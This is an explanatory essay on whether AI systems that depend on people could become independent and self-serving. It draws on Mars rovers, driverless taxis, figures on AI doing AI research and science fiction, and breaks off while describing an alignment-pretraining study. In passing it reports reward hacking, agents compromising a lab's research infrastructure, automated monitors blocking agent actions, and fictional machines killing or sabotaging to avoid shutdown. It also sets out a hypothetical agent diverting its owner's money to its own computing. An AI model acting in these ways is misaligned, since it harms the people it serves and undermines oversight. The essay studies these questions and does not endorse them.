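# Whether engineered systems that depend on people can become independent agents that serve themselves

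## What do dependence, independence and self-serving behaviour mean for a machine?

Engineers design artificial intelligence (AI) systems, companies pay for the buildings and electricity they run on, technicians replace the parts that fail, and somebody can always decide to switch them off. Science fiction has long shown machines that have broken free of their makers and act for their own benefit. On a common view, such machines belong to fiction because engineered systems depend on their designers and operators.

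The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, argues in a post that machines run on energy, materials and code that people supply, have an on-off switch, and have no motive of their own, however intelligent they become. To act against its programming, a machine would first have to come alive, meaning that it could reproduce and preserve its own existence independently of human will. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, reaches a similar conclusion in a paper that the university summarised in January 2026. He argues that AI always works towards a goal that people have set or trained into it, and that a data centre could not maintain itself without human help.

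This view combines two claims, one about what machines can do without people and one about whose ends they serve. The Internet Governance Project infers the second from the first: "Machines are not alive in this way; hence, they don't have a purpose." Yet the same post lists viruses, alongside cockroaches and rats, among the simple creatures that survive, replicate and compete with humans very well. A virus can't copy itself without the machinery of a living cell, but it still does well while harming its host. The two claims therefore need separate evidence.

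### Models, training and agents

Much of the current argument concerns language models and the agents that developers build from them. A language model is a large neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train the network on examples instead of writing its behaviour by hand. When the network makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the result.

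Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score may come from human judgements or, for mathematics and computer code, from an automatic check of the answer. Both stages rely on workers to collect, clean and label data, though developers now replace some of that labour with artificially generated examples. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

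Training produces a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it as easily as any other large file, but a copy does nothing until it runs on suitable chips with power and cooling. For questions of dependence, it therefore helps to define an "AI system" broadly, as a trained model together with the software, machines and people that make it run. Bengio and colleagues define it more narrowly, as the model and the software that turns it into a product. In their usage, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

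An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little direction between steps. A user often sets the goal in ordinary language. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in software called scaffolding, which turns some of its output into actions such as opening a web page, running a program or saving a note to memory. The result of each action goes back into the model as input, and the loop continues until the task ends or somebody stops it.

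### Five kinds of dependence

A system depends on people to the extent that it would stop working, improving or multiplying without them. One can test this by imagining the people gone and asking what would stop, and how soon. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), a paper about machine industry in space, describes dependence on human-controlled resources as "neither binary nor permanent". According to the paper, this dependence is likely to decline as machines grow more capable and as closure rises. Closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and know-how that a self-copying system can supply for itself.

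A machine can depend on people for its design, operation, energy and materials, repair, or copying, and it may need them for some of these but not others. For example, NASA's Perseverance rover, which has been on Mars since February 2021, depends on people to a different degree for each.

People designed Perseverance entirely. That history does little to settle whether it could become independent, since children owe their existence to their parents and commonly outlive them. Dependence on people for design matters for the future only if a system needs them to improve, as Perseverance does. In October 2026 the rover set a distance record for driving on another world, 45.22 kilometres. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) describes some of the work on Earth behind the record. After thousands of simulations, Verma's team raised the rover's tilt limit to 24 degrees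 and cut the minimum clearance under its belly to 20 centimetres. The engineers also changed the braking software and enabled the rover to work out its position by comparing images from the ground with images from orbit.

People also operate the Perseverance rover. According to the Space.com article *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*, human drivers have for decades studied the terrain and set waypoints, usually no more than about 100 metres apart, which NASA then transmits to Mars. For two drives in December 2025, an AI model set the waypoints instead. This saved the planners some work, but the rover then relied on a second system on Earth that people also built and run.

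Dependence on people for energy is less obvious. Perseverance carries a plutonium power source that nobody refuels. According to Geo News' *Nasa's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* (2026), the project manager, Steven Lee, said the source has many years of useful energy left. The rover could keep its heaters and computers going long after the last delivery from Earth. But people loaded the fuel before launch and the rover cannot renew it, so it will eventually need people for energy. A short trial without them would not detect this dependence.

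No one can reach the rover to repair it. It carries spare systems, and the team can work around some faults from Earth. For example, radiation on Mars flips bits in the memory of one of its processors, and Verma's team wrote software to cope with this. But no one could repair a broken wheel. The lack of a repair crew does not make the rover independent, because a machine that nobody repairs and that cannot repair itself has a limited life.

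Perseverance does not copy itself. People built the twin that engineers use for testing on Earth. AI models differ because their weights are easy to copy, although making the chips to run them takes a whole industry. A claim that an AI system has "copied itself" may therefore refer only to copying the weights.

### Three kinds of independence

On 19 June 2025 the Mars rover Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes each way and nobody on Earth can steer. Software called AutoNav steers the rover instead. It takes stereo images of the ground ahead, turns them into a three-dimensional map and selects the safest path towards a goal. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another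 Milestone* puts AutoNav's share of the rover's total distance at about 90%, compared with about 5% for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

This is operational autonomy, which means acting for a stretch of time without step-by-step human direction. Mark Maimone, deputy chief of the team that operates the rover, told Universe Today that it set the record by "making its own decisions about the path". That is a fair description of the path, but scientists choose the destinations, as Semafor's *Mars rover reaches new milestone* (2025) points out.

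Self-sufficiency is a much more demanding condition. A population of AI systems, with its machines and factories, is self-sufficient if it could keep running and multiplying with no people left. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes a milestone of this kind for forecasters. The definition refers to a population because any single machine wears out. The Perseverance rover has none of this ability, and would still have none if it could drive itself for a year at a time.

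Everyday talk of "autonomous" machines runs such things together. In Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues' *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), the word has two ordinary senses: being able to take care of oneself, and being free from outside control. Neither brings the other with it. NASA did not let its early Mars rovers use all their capacity for independent action, because a failure would have cost too much, and a large team of engineers managed them closely. Those machines could do more than their operators permitted. The opposite error, which Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust, is to leave a machine alone in conditions that are beyond it. (They call the first sense "self-sufficiency" too, but mean competence at a given job, so that even a thermostat has a good deal of it. Survival without people is a far higher bar.)

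*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own computing. It distinguishes the agent's "operational independence", the ability to work without real-time oversight, from its "resource autonomy", the ability to obtain and spend what it needs without a fixed human sponsor. Such an agent would no longer depend on one particular person, but it would still need customers, a company to rent it servers and crews to keep the power on. Judged by what would happen if all people disappeared, it would be hardly more self-sufficient than an agent whose owner pays the bills.

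The third kind of independence is having ends of one's own, rather than ends merely assigned by a designer or user. Immanuel Kant meant something close to this by autonomy, which he defined as the "property of the will by which it is a law to itself". The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) quotes this definition and argues that "independence" is the better word for what machines have. Philosophers disagree about what would make an end a system's own, but on any ordinary reading Perseverance has no such ends. People have them without being self-sufficient. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a Navy SEAL, who looks highly autonomous but relies at every point on his team and the wider Navy.

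Self-serving behaviour is a less demanding notion than having ends of one's own, and it is easier to observe. A system behaves in a self-serving way when it acts to keep itself going, or to gain resources, at the expense of the purpose it was built for. AutoNav keeps the rover intact by steering around boulders, but this serves the rover's purpose, because a wrecked rover gathers no data. Staying intact is here an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps to reach another. If the rover's software began to turn down worthwhile destinations to spare the wheels, that would be self-serving, and an engineer could establish this from the driving record without first deciding whether the rover wanted anything.

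A machine can also depart from its designers' wishes without serving itself. Mueller discusses a program that played a boat-racing game and scored more points by circling the course than it would have by winning the race. He attributes this to a fault in the reward structure, which programmers can correct. The program lacked alignment, meaning that it did not act as the people it was meant to serve intended. But the points did not keep it running or give it any resources, so this is a case of a badly specified purpose and provides little evidence about machines that serve themselves.

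### Whether dependence entails service

The two claims in the common view raise separate questions about any system: whether it could continue without those it relies on, and whom its activity benefits. It makes sense to describe either a dependent or an independent system as serving itself or serving others.

| | Serves others | Serves itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Dependent** | The Perseverance rover, which runs on human-made power, software and plans and gathers data for scientists | A tapeworm, which feeds on what its host has digested and gives nothing in return |
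| **Self-sufficient** | A factory on the Moon that builds copies of itself and ships its products to Earth (nobody has built one) | A pack of wolves in the wild; in fiction, a society of robots that has outlived its makers |

A machine can depend on people and still serve itself. A tapeworm has no gut and would starve without a host, but that need does not make it useful to the host. The common view overlooks this case because it recognises only two of these cells, the obedient tool and the robot society, and takes the absence of robot societies as proof that every machine is an obedient tool. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) portrays machines as parasites whose evolution people unknowingly drive forward, as *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) describes. A present-day equivalent would be an AI agent that a shopkeeper had put in charge of the accounts and that spent the takings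 on more computing for itself. It would be serving itself while depending on people for its electricity, its chips and every customer.

No host designed its tapeworm, whereas people choose what a machine's training rewards, test the result and withdraw versions they dislike. The tapeworm example therefore shows only that a dependent thing can serve itself, not that engineered things are likely to. But the argument that machines will stay in service then rests on people's ability to notice self-serving behaviour and act on it. A machine's need for electricity and spare parts matters only because it gives people the means to act.

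Those means give people less control if using them would do people serious harm. Switching off a machine is a weak threat when a hospital or a power grid would go down with it. Interdependence means that the system needs people and people come to need the system. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this mathematically. People in the model either keep up skills that do not rely on AI, which puts them at a small disadvantage in ordinary times, or let those skills lapse. As fewer people keep them up, people in the model have less control over how AI systems multiply.

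## What do AI systems still need people for?

People work at every stage in the life of a current AI system, from writing its training examples to replacing its broken chips. Some of this work is beyond any existing machine. Machines could do the rest, but people cost less, the law requires a person, or a company prefers to keep one. The reason for using people affects how long AI systems are likely to depend on them. A company that uses people for a task by choice can stop in an afternoon, but engineers may need many years to build a machine that can repair a power line.

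### From training data to daily operation

As language models have improved, developers have turned to doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult training problems and grade the answers. Mercor, a company that recruits such specialists, said in October 2025 that it was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over US$1.5 million a day. Models now do part of this work. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) say it is standard, when training leading models, to have models write training examples and grade the results. But they also list the reliability of a model's judgements about its own work as an unsolved problem, so developers still need people to check the grading.

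Training and running a model takes specialised chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. It employed more than 80,000 people at the end of 2024. In the published conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee guesses that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people largely because machines break down, though he says he does not know the industry well. Some of what chip factory workers know is not written in any manual.

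The chips then go into data centres. In September 2025, more than 6,000 people were working each day to build OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, according to the Associated Press. A finished data centre needs far fewer people, and software can make this need less obvious. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a training run on 16,384 chips that stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of these stoppages to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled almost all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. But restarting a job on healthy machines does not repair the broken ones, so without technicians the data centre would gradually run out of healthy machines.

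The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's consumption. That supply and the network connections depend on people who maintain power stations, mine ores and string cables. Lee cites the examples of climbing a telephone pole to replace a fibre-optic cable and moving through a crawl space to connect one. He argues that a robot might do 99% of such a job, but a person has to be on site for the remaining 1%, even if the site is a mine in Chile.

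Once a system is running, people supervise it, though they see very little of what it does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives figures for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These figures count only what the monitors caught, so they can't show how many problems the monitors missed that a person would have noticed.

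AI systems also need someone to pay for their computing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth. An agent normally spends money through an account that a person or company holds, although a cryptocurrency wallet needs only a digital key.

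Legally, too, a person or company generally has to answer for what an AI system does. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a customer about refunds, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay.

### How much of their own development AI systems carry out

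The human share of the work is changing fastest in AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, an AI system does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

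Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5, where a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. "Led" refers to AL4 and overstates Claude's independence, since a person may have chosen the task and written the instruction, and a person still supervises.

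Anthropic measured its own work, using internal messages and other records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. Records at least have an advantage over employees' impressions. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit group that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its problems included the sample and the framing of the questions, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

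OpenAI measured how often its researchers intervened in the work of AI agents. It used an AI classifier to find agent sessions with a clear outcome and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Among successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, over half had involved at least one human intervention during the previous six months, and the rest had involved none. The published share does not distinguish one-line corrections from interventions that saved a task from failure.

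The same data from OpenAI show that its agents had taken on a lot of ordinary work. Before June 2026, their total running time was below the working time of the research staff. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Researchers also seemed to be taking more technical questions to agents instead of colleagues. Attendance had fallen at the sessions where several teams helped others with their experiments, and one team had stopped holding its sessions to work on other improvements. But only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

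These figures don't show whether the research was any good. Kirgis and colleagues tested that from outside in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both of the resulting studies. Two cases is a very small sample, and researchers may judge harshly when someone else answers their question. Still, the result fits a distinction that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew two months earlier.

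Clark writes in *Automating AI Research* that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, but that it is unclear how much of the research it can automate. One of his examples is PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI agent can raise the scores of a small, freely available language model by training it further. By April 2026 the best agents reached 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had trained. Clark doubts that this gap will keep human researchers necessary for long. He argues that most progress in the field comes from making a system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which takes little originality. He estimates at least a 60% chance that AI R&D will be done with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

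The most recent outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from mid-August to late October and let it interview employees. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, by METR's main estimate, Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the cause, and its best guess was the use of AI in research. It warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks, which are harder to define and grade.

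Other researchers can't easily check this estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, defended the decision in a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In his summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though development could accelerate further.

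Faster research need not mean less dependence on researchers. By June 2026 Claude was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code, and human review of that code had become the bottleneck, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes. Anthropic called this a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If machines do a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest goes on at its old pace, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

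1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose machines take over 80% of the work and do it almost instantly. The whole process then runs at most five times as fast, because people still do the other 20% at their usual speed. If those people left, the work would stop. A company could therefore automate most of its research and still depend entirely on its researchers.

### What automation leaves to the operator

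Engineers met this problem long before language models existed. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. A designer who considers human operators unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not automate, and they also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

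People are poorly suited to supervising automatic systems. Bainbridge cited evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch over a mostly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Operators who seldom run a plant by hand also lose the skill to do so, yet they have to take over when conditions are unusual. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, might require the greatest investment in operator training.

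Bainbridge also noticed that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would lack this experience. Software companies may face the same difficulty, because the engineers who now review Claude's code learned to judge code by writing it.

Automating part of a job also changes the rest of it. Bradshaw and colleagues, in their paper on myths of autonomy, reject the idea that a machine can take a person's place in a task and leave everything else as it was. Someone has to instruct the machine, monitor it and coordinate its work with other people's. They also object to ranking machines by "levels of autonomy", since one machine may need no help with part of a task and constant help with another part. The same objection applies to Anthropic's index, because an outsider who knows that Claude leads 26% of the work still does not know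 what people contribute to that 26%, or what would happen if they stopped.

Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues proposed a more detailed method in *Coactive Design* (2014). The designer divides the work into small steps and, for each step, asks who could do it alone and where help would make a difference. A dependence is "hard" if the step cannot go ahead without help, and "soft" if help only makes it quicker or more reliable. The designer then makes sure the person and the machine can each follow what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it. A team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used this approach when it won a 2013 contest for simulated disaster-response robots, run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

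This method is useful for judging independence because it lists the points at which a system needs a person, rather than giving a single score. An agent may complete nearly every step alone and still be unable to finish because one step requires a person.

### The staff behind driverless taxis

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers in driverless taxis that still sometimes get help from people. When a car meets a situation its software cannot resolve, such as an unclear road closure, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant looks at the car's camera images and answers the question or suggests a route. The software continues to control the car and can reject the suggestion.

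In February 2026, Waymo told US senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one assistant for roughly every 43 cars. About half of the assistants were in the Philippines.

The ratio of workers to cars depends heavily on which workers are counted. In November 2023 Cruise, a Waymo competitor that has since closed, said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The same month, the *New York Times* reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for every car. The two figures are compatible because operations staff include many people besides remote assistants. The Waymo figure also leaves out everyone who cleans, charges and repairs the fleet. Comparing Cruise in 2023 with Waymo in 2026 does not establish a trend, because the companies used different cars and software.

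An average also doesn't show when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for an assistant to confirm. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day. But so many requests came in at once that the assistants fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service. Seventy people had been enough on ordinary days because cars usually needed help for unrelated reasons, but the power cut gave much of the local fleet the same problem at once.

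Some of the remaining work is very simple. A Waymo car can't set off if a passenger leaves a door open, and in early 2026 the company tried paying DoorDash delivery drivers in Atlanta to close the doors. The technology for self-closing car doors already exists, and Waymo said its later vehicles would have them. Until then, sending a person occasionally was cheaper than refitting the fleet.

Remote assistance is harder to classify. Waymo's cars cross most dead traffic lights without help, so a remote assistant's answer often makes the journey safer but isn't strictly necessary. In other cases, the car would stay where it was without an answer. Lee recalls in his conversation with Cotra that Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago. Observers expected to predict from this when it would reach 99.99%, but they could not. The last cases took much longer than the early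 progress suggested, and the remote staff are there to handle them.

### Work that machines cannot do and work that people keep

Skilled repair in unpredictable places is the clearest example of work that machines cannot yet take over. Lee points out that a human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and that a human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Cotra thinks robots are probably limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies. If so, better AI could quickly remove much of the difficulty, even without better hands. People may also still be needed to choose worthwhile research questions and recognise sound answers, although the evidence for this is two rejected studies and the companies' own accounts.

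People do much of the work beside machines because automating it would cost more. Lee says that for most factory tasks, a simple robot can do 90% of the job more cheaply and durably than a humanoid one, if a person puts the box of parts next to it. Carrying the box over isn't worth automating. Such arrangements can last a long time, but higher wages or cheaper robots would end them.

The law keeps people in other roles. California's rules for testing driverless cars require a communication link between the car and a remote operator, regardless of how well the car drives on its own. In the Air Canada case, the chatbot answered the customer without human help, but the tribunal held the company liable because it was responsible for the information on its website. Better software would not change either rule, but a legislature could, and companies that want to spend less on staff have a reason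 to ask for that.

People choose to keep some decisions for themselves, including those about the direction of AI development. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. People made these decisions because they owned the computers and judged the risk too high, not because the models lacked the ability to make them.

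The same episode shows that people can hold back one AI system without slowing research much as a whole. In August OpenAI placed further restrictions on a model called Astra, because preliminary evidence suggested that its hacking ability might have reached the level the company classes as critical. The computing power allocated to models of that class fell by another 59.2% in the following week, but researchers moved much of the capacity to other models, which made up for about 85% of the reduction.

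Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, want people to stay in AI research as a matter of policy. Their proposal, which they call "co-improvement", is that developers should build AI systems that are good at doing research with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors, instead of trying to remove people from the process as soon as possible. They argue that this would be safer, because people could steer the work at each step, and faster, because people and AI systems have different strengths.

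The claim about speed is the weaker of the two, and the proposal depends on it. Weston and Foerster wrote in December 2025 that people still did most AI research, but they expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects. If people come to slow the work down, as code reviewers already do at Anthropic, a company that keeps them in the process will lose time, and its competitors may decide not to keep them.

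## How does science fiction picture machines that serve themselves?

Stories about self-serving machines differ in what the machine wants, where that motive comes from and who keeps the machine running. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, first published in Czech in 1920 and in English in 1923, introduced the word "robot". It begins with a company that sells artificial workers by the thousand as cheaper replacements for human ones.

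### Robots that cannot make robots

Čapek's robots are made of an artificial living substance, and the engineer who designed them left out whatever did not help them work. The best last about twenty years, and none can have children. By the second act, manufacturers everywhere are ordering more, governments have armed them as soldiers, and human births have stopped. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse.

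The characters disagree about why the robots revolt. Dr Gall, a physiologist at the factory, confesses that he secretly made a few hundred robots more irritable and more human. Helena, the general manager's wife, had asked him to, hoping that robots would not hate people if they were more like them. One of the altered robots, Radius, says he wants to be "master over people". But Busman, who keeps the accounts, points out that Gall altered only about one robot in a million. He blames the number of robots, which grew because customers kept ordering them. His theory explains why the revolt succeeds better than why it starts.

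The rebels' manifesto tells robots to kill all people, spare the factories, railways and mines, and then go back to work. A year later the robots are still serving the purpose their masters gave them, though there are no people to use what they make. They have dug up a billion tons of coal and have nine million spindles running, and they have no room left for the goods.

The managers had expected to be safe because the robots depended on them. The only record of how to make a robot is a manuscript in the factory's safe, and Domin, the general manager, had planned to sail away with it and dictate terms within a month. The plan fails partly because Helena has burned the manuscript, and partly because the robots have started killing people without first securing the formula. Within a year, eight million robots have died, and the rest beg Alquist, a builder and the last human being alive, to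 rediscover the method. The robots did need people to avoid extinction, but they recognized this too late for the managers' threat to deter them.

Seton Hill University's *RUR*, an essay on Čapek's play, quotes the robot leader Damon promising to build "a thousand steam-powered mothers". But the machines produce only lumps of flesh. The robots' survival then depends on something close to a miracle, when two of them fall in love and Alquist calls them Adam and Eve.

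### A machine that nobody understands

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine brings them air, food, music and conversation. The story has no robot rebellion, but Kuno, a young man who dislikes this life, says the Machine no longer serves human goals. He thinks it keeps people alive only because it needs them, like blood cells in its arteries, and says that "if it could work without us, it would let us die".

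Forster leaves open whether the Machine wants anything. When Kuno climbs to the surface, long white worms come out of the shaft and drag him back underground, along with every loose branch and fern nearby. The worms belong to the Mending Apparatus, which has also closed the hole he made. Readers can interpret the attack as malice or as routine maintenance.

People still tend the Machine, but each knows only a small part of it. Those who understood the whole died long ago and left instructions, which their successors divided among themselves. When faults appear, the inhabitants complain and then get used to them, even to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water. Then beds fail to arrive all over the world, and the committee in charge admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Eventually the Machine stops and the people inside die. They had given up respirators years earlier and stopped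 going outside. The Machine and its inhabitants depend on each other, but neither can keep the other going.

### Computers that defend themselves

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft and kills all but one of the crew. The film largely leaves HAL's motive for the viewer to interpret. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, which he developed alongside the film, HAL's designers built it to report information truthfully, but its orders require it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who are awake. This conflict causes HAL to start making mistakes. When the astronauts discuss disconnecting it, HAL kills to prevent that and to complete the mission alone. It remains vulnerable even then, because the surviving astronaut can shut it down by removing parts by hand.

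In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future says that Skynet, a US defence network, saw all people as a threat and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. He also mentions automated factories that built Skynet's patrol machines. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet became self-aware, that its operators tried to switch it off, and that it responded by starting a nuclear war. Neither film explains how the factories got power, ore and chips after a war that would have wrecked the industries supplying them.

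The machines in *The Matrix* (1999) still need people. They have won a war, but people blocked out the sunlight that powered them, so the machines farm human bodies for energy and occupy the prisoners' minds with a simulated world. The physics does not work, since a body gives off no more energy than its food contains and the machines would get more by burning the food. But the film depicts a machine society that depends on people without serving them, like the parasitic machines in Butler's *Erewhon*. In a 2003 sequel, *The Matrix Reloaded*, a program says the machines would accept a lower level of survival if they lost their human power supply, and a councillor in the last human city observes that its people rely on machines for heat and air.

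Isaac Asimov imagined a less violent form of self-protection in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which four computers called Machines manage the world economy. They make small errors that weaken their opponents, and Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, concludes that the errors are deliberate. The Machines must not allow humanity to come to harm, and they protect themselves because they judge that humanity would suffer without them. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether the Machines still serve people or have taken over.

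### What the stories take for granted

Popular versions of the story often begin when a machine suddenly acquires a will to live. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, objects that such plots confuse intelligence with motivation. In people, he argues, reasoning comes with drives to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection is competitive. An engineer could build a machine that reasons well and has no such drives. The objection works well against Skynet, which becomes hostile when it becomes intelligent, but less well against HAL or Asimov's Machines, which may protect themselves only as a means to other goals.

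The stories also tend to put all the machines on one side. Čapek's robots answer a single worldwide appeal to revolt, although rival governments had bought them to fight one another. Čapek's character Domin wants factories in every country to make "National Robots" with different colours and languages, so that they will hate each other and leave people safe, but the revolt comes before he can try it. In the *Matrix* sequels, the machines are instead divided. Some programs hide from deletion, and one, Agent Smith, copies himself until he threatens both people and machines.

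The films are least convincing about upkeep. Pinker writes that, without human cooperation, an AI system seeking power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". It would have to build its own processors, the infrastructure that supplies them and the robotic limbs that connect it to the world. *The Terminator* covers this difficulty with a brief mention of automated factories. Čapek and Forster, who wrote before electronic computers existed, built their plots around it. The robots in *R.U.R.* have nearly complete closure, with plenty of coal, machinery and labour, but they don't know how to make more robots.

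Pinker allows for an exception if people work to give a machine control over much of the engineered world, and in several of these stories they do. Governments arm Čapek's robots, the military puts Skynet in charge of its weapons, and Forster's citizens give up the equipment they would need to leave. In each case people hand over control for convenience or advantage, well before anything goes badly wrong.

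### How stories shape expectations

Uprising is only one theme in writing about AI. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity, and they hope for freedom from work but fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will no longer need one another. Finally, they hope for power over others but fear that the machines will rebel. Control links each hope to its fear, because the hopes depend on people keeping control of the machines.

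Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, surveyed the British public about these ideas. They asked respondents who had heard of AI to describe it as they would to a friend, gave them a working definition, and asked for their reactions to eight claims based on the four pairs. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Only one claim, that AI would make life easier, drew more excitement than concern. The survey does not show that fiction caused the concern, since people also hear about AI from the news and at work. The researchers also chose the eight claims in advance, so the survey could not show which worries people would have raised unprompted.

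Stories may also influence people who build or regulate machines. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the researcher Beth Singler says that most AI narratives are written by and for young white men and that this directly affects AI researchers and their work. Dihal cites a US Navy report that referred to Asimov's laws of robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey orders and protect themselves. Dihal calls the laws a storytelling device. Asimov's plots often depend on the laws producing results that nobody intended, so the laws are a poor model for a safety standard.

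### Whether models learn the part

Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of rebellious machines. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model may draw on those descriptions to predict how such a character behaves. If a model misbehaves because its training text portrays AI systems as misbehaving, researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment."

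*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four language models that differed mainly in the writing about AI in their training text. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on roughly 550 billion fragments of text. One received ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most writing about AI, including passages about fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The other two received the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

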